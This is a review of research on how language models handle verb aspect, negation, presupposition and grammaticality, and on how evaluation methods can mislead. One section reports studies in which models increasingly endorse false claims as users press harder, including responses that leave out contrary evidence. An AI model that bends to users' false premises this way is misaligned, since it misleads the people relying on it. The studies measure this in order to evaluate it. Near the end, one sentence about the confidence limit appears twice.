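Gemma gave the expected answer, "false", only 3% of the time and answered "true" 50% of the time. The remaining 47% of its answers, and the remaining 49% of DeepSeek's, must be "unknown" or unreadable. "Unknown" is defensible because the carpenter may have started again after the storm. If both "false" and "unknown" counted as correct, Gemma would score up to 50% and DeepSeek up to 53%, about the same as Llama's 49%. Only GLM-4 would be clearly worse, at 25%. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore comes from which of the two reasonable answers they gave.

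The interruptions also show that the models did not always follow the simple rule. On average, an interruption lowered the share of "true" answers from 91% to 54% for telic events, but only from 99% to 93% for activities. The larger drop for telic events may reflect some sensitivity to endpoints, but it may also reflect differences between the interruptions. The storm destroys what the carpenter is building, while the hail might not stop the athletes. Adding the same clause to both sentences, such as "but then they had to stop", would make the comparison fairer.

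### Prompts that cure one error and cause another

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. One explained the difference between activities and goal-directed actions. Another asked for a chain of thought, and a "counterfactual" prompt asked the model to imagine interruptions before answering. To measure whether a model distinguishes the two kinds of event, they used this formula:

gap = accuracy on activities − share of open-ended telic items answered "true"

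The gap is 100 points for a perfect model. It is 0 for a model that always answers "true" and also for one that always answers "unknown". The published scores give these averages for the seven models:

| Prompt | Open-ended telic | Activity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 9% | 99% | 8 points |
| Definition | 35% | 94% | 32 points |
| Chain of thought | 67% | 60% | 27 points |
| Counterfactual | 80% | 22% | 3 points |

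With the counterfactual prompt, Llama's accuracy on open-ended telic events rose from 2% to 97%, but its accuracy on activities fell from 98% to zero. It went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. Ma and Miyao describe this trade-off as a calibration crisis. The gaps suggest a more mixed result, since the definition and the chain of thought both helped models tell the two kinds of event apart, while the counterfactual prompt mostly changed their default answer.

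The wording of the prompts contributed to the new errors. With the counterfactual prompt, models had to list three situations in which the action takes place but the claimed result does not. No such situation exists for running, because anyone who was running ran. With the chain-of-thought prompt, models had to say whether the action had a defined endpoint and whether it was completed. Running has no endpoint and nothing to complete, and a model that truthfully says so can easily go on to answer "unknown". A neutral request to reason step by step would be a better test of whether reasoning helps.

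### Do larger models do better?

The researchers also tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with the direct-answer prompt:

| Parameters | Open-ended telic | Activity | Interrupted telic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 100% | 21% |
| 7 billion | 47% | 97% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 39% | 98% | 24% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 92% | 53% |
| 72 billion | 84% | 97% | 43% |

The 32-billion-parameter model handled both kinds of uninterrupted event well without special instructions or written reasoning, so the smaller models' failure is not a general limit of language models. Ma and Miyao say that performance improves monotonically with size, but the 14-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one on open-ended telic events, and the 72-billion model did worse than the 32-billion one. With 100 items per condition, both drops could be due to chance. The large jump between 14 and 32 billion parameters is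 much more convincing, although it comes from a single model family.

### What do people conclude?

People often accept the inference that the theory rejects. Pruś and colleagues asked 108 native English speakers questions such as whether "I was boiling an egg" necessarily means that "I boiled an egg" is also true. The questions covered 50 verb phrases, and each person saw about half. Nearly all the atelic phrases got a clear "yes", as the theory predicts. Of the 30 telic phrases, only four got a clear "no": "write a novel", "find a parking spot", "reach the summit" and "return home". Twenty of the telic phrases describe events that take time, such as building a house, and the answers leaned towards "yes" for 12 of those 20. One participant reported considering how likely the person was to complete the action.

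To test whether people had failed to imagine an interruption, Pruś and colleagues later added one to each sentence, such as a camping stove that ran out of fuel while someone was boiling an egg. Answers moved significantly towards "no" for only about half of the telic events that take time. For some of the rest, such as writing a novel, most answers were already "no". For others, people still disagreed even though the text made the outcome clear. They were divided on whether someone who gave up before the last chapter "read a book", perhaps because one can read a book for an afternoon without finishing it.

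A model that answers "true" for the gazebo without a storm therefore makes an inference that many people make about similar events. That answer is wrong under ImperfectiveNLI's instructions, which rule out common-sense assumptions, but it is weak evidence that models process events differently from people, especially without a human score on the same items.

Pruś and colleagues also put their questions to GPT-4, which had to answer "yes" or "no" without written reasoning. These are some of its results for telic events, averaged over three sets of 100 runs:

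| Phrase | "Yes" without interruption | "Yes" with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| build a house | 0% | 0% |
| draw a circle | 0% | 0% |
| boil an egg | 25% | 0% |
| eat a strawberry | 94% | 0% |
| read a book | 0% | 85% |

GPT-4 clearly did not treat every "was doing" as "did". Across 20 telic events that take time, it answered "yes" 38% of the time when the sentence mentioned no interruption and 5% when it mentioned one. The seven smaller models answered "true" 91% and 54% of the time, respectively, but their tests used different verbs, prompts and answer options. With an interruption, GPT-4 answered "yes" less than 5% of the time for 19 of the 20 phrases. The exception was "read a book", for which the rate rose from 0% to 85% when the sentence said that the reader never finished.

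Expectations about completion do not explain GPT-4's answers well. People nearly always finish drawing a circle, yet GPT-4 never accepted that inference, while it nearly always accepted the one about the strawberry. "Build a house" and "draw a circle" are stock examples in linguistics, so its training data may have included discussions of them. In Ma and Miyao's test, by contrast, verbs of creation such as "build" were among the hardest. Accuracy on interrupted items, averaged over the seven models, was 18% for these verbs and 46% for verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross". But there were only eight motion verbs, and without interruptions the gap was only 7 points, about four answers out of 56.

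GPT-4 is also an old model with no built-in reasoning mode, so its results are weak evidence about current frontier models, which can reason at length before answering.

### Aspect in stories

In a story, "was washing the dishes" can also suggest that the washing still matters to what happens next. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 short stories from earlier research on human readers. One story has two versions that differ only in whether Rob "was washing" or "washed" the dishes. In both, Alisha arranges flowers in a vase, and several sentences later there is a loud noise.

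The seven models were GPT-4o and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. None has a built-in reasoning mode. The researchers used 30 versions of each prompt to reduce the effect of any one wording.

One task asked whether a short description of the outcome was true, such as "Lena downstairs" after a story in which Lena "ran" or "was running" down the stairs. The table shows how often models and people gave the expected answer:

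| Verb form | Description | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched people when the event was complete and did much worse when it was still in progress. Removing the rest of the story did not solve the problem, so text length was not the main cause.

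For "was running", de Langis and colleagues treat the unfinished outcome as false, whereas ImperfectiveNLI treats it as unknown unless the text reports a failure. By ImperfectiveNLI's standard, the best answer about Lena is "can't decide", which was one of the options. Models chose "can't decide" or "both" in only 9% of all responses, so this ambiguity explains only part of their low scores. The comparison with people does not depend on which standard is right, since people and models judged the same descriptions.

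Another task asked what caused the surprise at the end. Like people, models named the dishes more often when Rob "was washing" them than when he "washed" them, and larger models came closer to human rates. The verb form therefore affected their interpretation, even though many of the same models had judged the outcomes badly. When Rob had already washed the dishes, models were less likely than people to name them as the cause. This is hardly a mistake, because dishes that have already been washed are unlikely to cause a sudden noise.

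In a third task, models filled in the missing letters of a word. Psychologists use this task to test whether an idea is still active in a reader's mind. Models completed the word from the key event about a third less often at the end of the story than just after the event. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models lose track of events that human readers keep in mind, but they caution that a model's attention to earlier text works very differently from human memory.

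### Do models represent the difference internally?

Ma and Miyao argue that when models treat "was building" as if it meant "built", they register the verb form but still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They measured how similar BERT's internal representations of the two forms were for four classes of telic verb. The classes with the most similar representations produced the fewest errors (r = −0.93), whereas they should have produced the most if the models were simply confusing the forms.

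This evidence is weak because the correlation is based on only four points and is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). BERT was also not among the models tested, and its representations may differ from theirs. Typical similarities varied little, from about 0.75 for verbs of creation to 0.78 for verbs of motion.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which were both tested on ImperfectiveNLI, and trained simple classifiers to identify a sentence's tense and aspect from each model's internal activity. The best classifiers scored 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models, where 1 is a perfect score. Tense and aspect also corresponded to nearly independent directions in that activity.

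The researchers then pushed the models' activity along these directions during open-ended writing. This produced the intended tense in 94% of Llama's sentences and 96% of Qwen's, and the intended aspect in 66% of Llama's and 51% of Qwen's, without making the text break down. The models therefore use this information when they write. The method was imprecise, however. In all three published examples of pushing Llama towards the present tense, the model began to describe a 25-year-old.

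These results make it unlikely that Llama answered "true" about the gazebo because it failed to detect "was building". But the classifiers already scored above 90% at the input layer, before the model had combined any words, so much of their success may come from detecting "was" and "-ing". In 2019, TEA showed a similar gap in BERT, whose representations distinguished correct combinations such as "will visit" from errors such as "will visiting" but did not support the right inferences.

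Klerings and colleagues studied only the verb form. To solve the paradox, a model must also represent that building a gazebo has an endpoint and running does not, and combine this with the verb form. Researchers could test this by training a classifier to detect from Llama's internal activity whether an event has an endpoint, then applying it to the items Llama gets wrong. If the classifier still works on those items, Llama probably has the information but fails to use it. If not, the problem more likely lies in how Llama represents the event.

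## What does a failure or a pass show about the model?

When Llama 3.1 8B answers that the carpenter built the gazebo, it may not have learned the difference between "was building" and "built", or it may have learned it and failed to use it in this test. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for people in 1965, between competence (what a speaker knows about a language) and performance (what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion). A tired person who says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" still knows English grammar.

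### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. To answer, the model has to interpret a question about language as well as identify "keys" as plural.

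Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly. They tested six older models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, none of which wrote out any reasoning. In one task, the models chose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and in another between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

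The linguist Roni Katzir argued that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models. In his view, people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model because its probabilities follow directly from its weights and the text in front of it. Hu and Levy reply that a model can correct some errors when the prompt contains examples or when it reasons before answering. Gu and Chen's results with a newer model support this reply, since reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent in their test.

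*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists three reasons why a model might perform below its competence: extra demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference from other processes inside the model. The shortcut that Zhou and colleagues found, which overrides a model's representation of "not gas", would be a case of interference.

### Task demands hurt small models more

Developmental psychologists have long worried about task demands, which are features of a test that make it harder but aren't part of the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, so a test that required them to speak would underestimate what they know.

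Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers tested each of four abilities in an easier and a harder format. One item said that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Models had to write the answer in the harder format, while in the easier one the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers. For grammar and word prediction, the harder format asked the model a question, and the easier one read its probabilities directly.

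For the tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the cost of the harder format as

demand gap = log odds of a correct answer in the easier format − log odds in the harder format

where the log odds for an accuracy of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap shrank significantly as models grew for analogies, grammar and word prediction (which used log probabilities instead), but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. The Pythia models were an exception, with a roughly constant gap at every size. In a separate test, the researchers followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training and found that the easier formats revealed its abilities earlier.

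A larger model can do better on a controlled set for two reasons. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did far better than smaller versions on open-ended events such as building a gazebo. It may understand aspect better, or it may just be better at following the instruction to answer "Unknown" when a text leaves something open. Items in which "Unknown" is obviously right, such as "The carpenter owned a hammer" followed by "The carpenter built a gazebo", would help separate these explanations.

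### Probabilities are not a pure measure of competence

Hu and Levy's advice applies less well to chat models. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which extends the BLiMP approach to rare words, reports that training models to follow instructions consistently lowered their accuracy on comparisons of sentence probabilities. This may be because a chat model's probabilities also reflect the style of dialogue it has learned. The same training can make it easier to draw out a model's knowledge of grammar by asking it questions.

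*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model gave higher scores than reading its probabilities on scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some students passed" that not all of them did. But the study defined accuracy as the share of "true" responses over all items, so a model that answered "true" to every item would score 100%. The advantage of asking could therefore come partly from a tendency to agree.

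Even for base models, a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. According to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), comparing the probabilities of two sentences is informative about grammar only if the sentences convey very similar messages, as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" do. "Smith knew that ITEL had won" and "Smith believed that ITEL had won" differ too much in meaning, so a test of factivity has to compare the probabilities of answers instead. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), classifiers that read a model's internal activity identified grammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did. A model that fails a test based on probabilities may therefore still have the knowledge being tested.

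### A gap in the training data or a deeper weakness?

If a model fails because it has rarely seen a certain kind of item, a few examples may be enough to correct the problem. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a test. They took a model that did well on an ordinary dataset and badly on a challenge set, trained it briefly on a small part of the challenge set, and then tested it on unseen items from both datasets. They interpreted the results as follows:

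| Challenge score | Original score | Likely explanation | Challenge sets with this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked such items | Negation, word overlap |
| Hardly changes | Stays high | The model has a deeper weakness | Spelling errors, long premises |
| May or may not rise | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains artifacts | Numbers, misleading sentences in a reading test |

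The NLI models, ESIM and DA, were both trained on MNLI and were among those that failed on HANS. The negation set added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. This doesn't change the correct label, but the word "not" pushed the models towards "contradiction". After training on only 100 examples from the negation set, ESIM had closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on MNLI and the negation set, and it still did well on MNLI.

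However, ESIM may have learned only to ignore that one phrase, since the training and test items both contained it. The result shows that the original failure was easy to correct, but not that ESIM can handle "not" in a sentence whose meaning depends on it. A stronger test is whether the training also improves performance on other kinds of items, as Yoon and colleagues' training on negated questions did.

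A failure to improve can also be weak evidence. ESIM's score on the set with long premises was only 2.5% below its original score to begin with, so there was little to correct. The result for spelling errors is more convincing because ESIM did not adapt to them even when Liu and colleagues gave it information about the letters in each word.

On the set about numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples but got worse at MNLI. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic so quickly. Three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of the set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on inferences from tables, where training on altered items raised scores on those items but lowered them on the original test.

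Researchers could apply the same method to the gazebo problem by training Llama on about 100 items and testing it with new verbs. The training items would need balanced labels, because if they were all about unfinished projects, Llama could learn to answer "Unknown" every time and would then fail on items about running.

### Judges may agree that an answer is wrong but not why

When a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can read it to look for the mistake. Many studies now use another model to do this and sort the failures into categories. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested how far such categories can be trusted.

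Twelve models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and nine open-weight models, wrote out solutions to school maths problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, also one of the twelve, looked for evidence of several kinds of failure in these solutions. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later error makes the rest wrong.

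Half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one category of failure, and each received the label of the first category it matched in a fixed order. Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, depending on that order. Checking for drift before collapse changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models.

Native speakers then judged 179 of the solutions. The table gives their agreement as kappa:

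| Raters | Question | Solutions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and the first group of speakers | Is the answer correct? | 178 | 0.93 |
| Claude and the first group of speakers | Did the model notice a detail and drop it? | 142 | 0.09 |
| First and second groups of speakers | Did the model notice a detail and drop it? | 121 | 0.66 |
| Claude with the speakers' instructions and the second group | Did the model notice a detail and drop it? | 106 | 0.64 |

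The result in the second row is largely due to the original prompt rather than to a category too vague to use. The people agreed fairly well with each other, and so did Claude once it had their instructions. The original prompt had a broader definition, gave no example, and told Claude to look for evidence of every kind of failure. Beesetty cannot tell which of these differences mattered most. Both groups of people also saw the same example, which may have made them agree more.

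Some of the apparent reasoning failures were errors in the questions. One problem was to find what percentage of some puppies had spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs had "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the answer from 89% to 11%, but the answer key still had 89%. None of the twelve models got these items right. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 solutions that people reviewed as compositional collapse, while the two groups of speakers gave that label to 4 and 8.

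The study covers only eight types of maths problem and one main category, so its figures may not apply to tests of language, though the same checks are possible there. Nguyen and Salim's finding that models often fact-check a belief is more trustworthy because the researchers compared the judge's labels with their own. Even a reliable label describes only the written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the answer. A controlled change to the question gives better evidence of the cause. If a model seems to have dropped the detail about spots, a researcher can repeat that detail at the end of the problem and see whether the answer improves.

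### False assumptions in ordinary requests

In KaBLE's belief task, models misunderstood the task, so they checked facts when they should have reported what the user believed. But people who ask chatbots for information often assume something false, and then they need the model to check the facts.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of presupposition strength. A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one. These are the results for GPT-OSS 20B, with reasoning off and at medium effort. The example claim is false because the Great Sphinx is west of the Nile.

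| Request | All claims, off | All claims, medium | False claims, off | False claims, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 59.5% | 70.6% | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| Mentions having heard that it is, and asks for more | 62.3% | 70.7% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| Calls it widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 54.8% | 69.7% | 47.9% | 63.4% |
| Asks for help writing an article that confirms it | 49.4% | 63.2% | 30.0% | 50.2% |
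| Demands a report that confirms it | 44.9% | 54.5% | 15.5% | 29.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy at every level of insistence, but accuracy fell by about the same amount from the least to the most insistent requests (14.6 points without reasoning and 16.1 with it). The overall figures understate the problem because they combine true and false claims. With medium reasoning, the model agreed with the user more often as the requests became more insistent, so its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 81.2% on true claims but fell by 49 points on false ones.

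Lack of knowledge explains little of this fall, because the model rejected 78.8% of the false claims when asked neutrally. The other models fell less:

| Accuracy on false claims | Neutral question, reasoning off | Demand for a report, reasoning off | Neutral question, reasoning on | Demand for a report, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7% | 36.5% | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.2% | 46.5% | 78.9% | 52.9% |
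| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 54.3% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% | 57.2% | 84.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 45.3% | 84.0% | 58.8% |

(GPT-5 Mini's "off" setting is minimal reasoning.)

Sathyanathan and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not change the underlying trend. Every model's performance still fell, but reasoning reduced the fall on false claims by about a third for Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

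The five levels differ in the task as well as in the strength of the assumption. The first three ask for information, and the last two ask for writing that supports the claim. A model may write a one-sided report because it has accepted the claim or because the user asked for one. The report could mislead the user in either case, but the remedies might differ. A neutral request for a report on where the Sphinx stands would separate the effects of the assumption and the writing task.

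The researchers also read the reasoning behind 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B supported false claims. In 43% of cases they saw what they call deceptive behaviour, such as leaving out contrary evidence. Beesetty's results are a reason to have other people repeat this classification before relying on the percentage.

### "Should" and "should not" in ethical dilemmas

Negation could also matter when people ask a chatbot for moral advice. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) audited 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has a chance to rob a store. Models had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should rob it, or with one that he should not. They had to give their decision before explaining it, so the written explanation could not influence the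 decision, although some models could reason beforehand.

The main result concerns four small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini. Their endorsement of the proposed actions appeared to rise from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not". To get the second figure, Elkins and Chun counted every disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement. Converting the figures back into agreement shows what the models did:

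| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

The small models disagreed with both proposals about three quarters of the time. They may ignore "not" and oppose most of the actions, or they may tend to answer "disagree" to anything. Dilemmas cannot separate these explanations, because they have no clear right answers. Adding easy cases, such as whether a driver should stop for a child in the road, would help, because a model that ignores "not" would agree with both the proposal to stop and its negation, while one that favours "disagree" would reject both.

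Elkins and Chun also had two people code 198 of the responses. The original measure counted 102 of them as endorsements, but 39 were not, and in 25 of those 39 the explanation opposed the action. The published endorsement rates are therefore upper limits. In the human coding, estimated support for the actions across all 16 models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", so the scoring produced most of the dramatic rise. The inconsistency is still real, since 32% of the coded responses from the small models gave a decision that conflicted with the explanation.

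Small models gave consistent answers to a dilemma about a soldier firing on a building, although Elkins and Chun say the models ignored the negation. These models endorsed firing 100% of the time with both "should" and "should not". Under the paper's scoring, this means they agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not.

A third phrasing, in which the repairman should "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", produced an apparent endorsement rate of 100% across the dilemmas in the small models. This phrasing changes the goal and adds a condition as well as a negation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of negation alone. Hasan and colleagues nevertheless cite the uncorrected figures of 77% and 100% as rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models,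 uses the same measure without the human correction, so its rates of 80% to 97% for some models need the same caution.

Reasoning seemed to help. Grok 4.1's endorsement rate varied by 20 percentage points across all the phrasings with reasoning, and by 47 without it. But neither audit tested whether models obey instructions that contain "not". A model that gives inconsistent opinions about whether somebody should rob a store might still reliably follow the instruction "do not delete this file".

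### What a pass shows

A pass shows that a model can answer these items correctly in this format, but not how it does so. A model could pass the set about numbers by using three rules about wording. BERT passed HANS after training on similar examples, but on long sentences of another kind it still usually gave the wrong answer that the shortcut predicts.

Later models can also pass a familiar test and fail an altered one. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes this as a robustness problem, meaning that adequate performance turns out to be unstable. The survey reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini could solve many standard tests of recognizing a person's false belief, but small changes to the tests still caused errors. Both models are now old, and stronger models may be less fragile.

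Tasks in invented languages are one way to reduce the help a model gets from familiar items. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong scores on established benchmarks had difficulty with such tasks, and suggested that some of those benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. But invented languages may add demands of their own, so a failure on these tasks needs the same scrutiny as any other.

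A model that passes the "before" and "after" set may still miss one of those words in a long email. Researchers can test this by placing the controlled sentences in progressively longer passages. If accuracy falls equally for "before" and "after", length is probably the problem. If it falls only for "before", the model may be treating every event as real again.

Even a perfect score leaves room for errors on new items of the same kind. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent items, the highest error rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

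1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors on n independent items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.5% for 200 items. But if the 200 items come from 25 frames and the model tends to get a whole frame right or wrong, the effective n is closer to 25 and the limit is closer to 11.3%. The formula also assumes that new items resemble the tested ones, so the limit doesn't apply to how often the model will misread "before" in an email.
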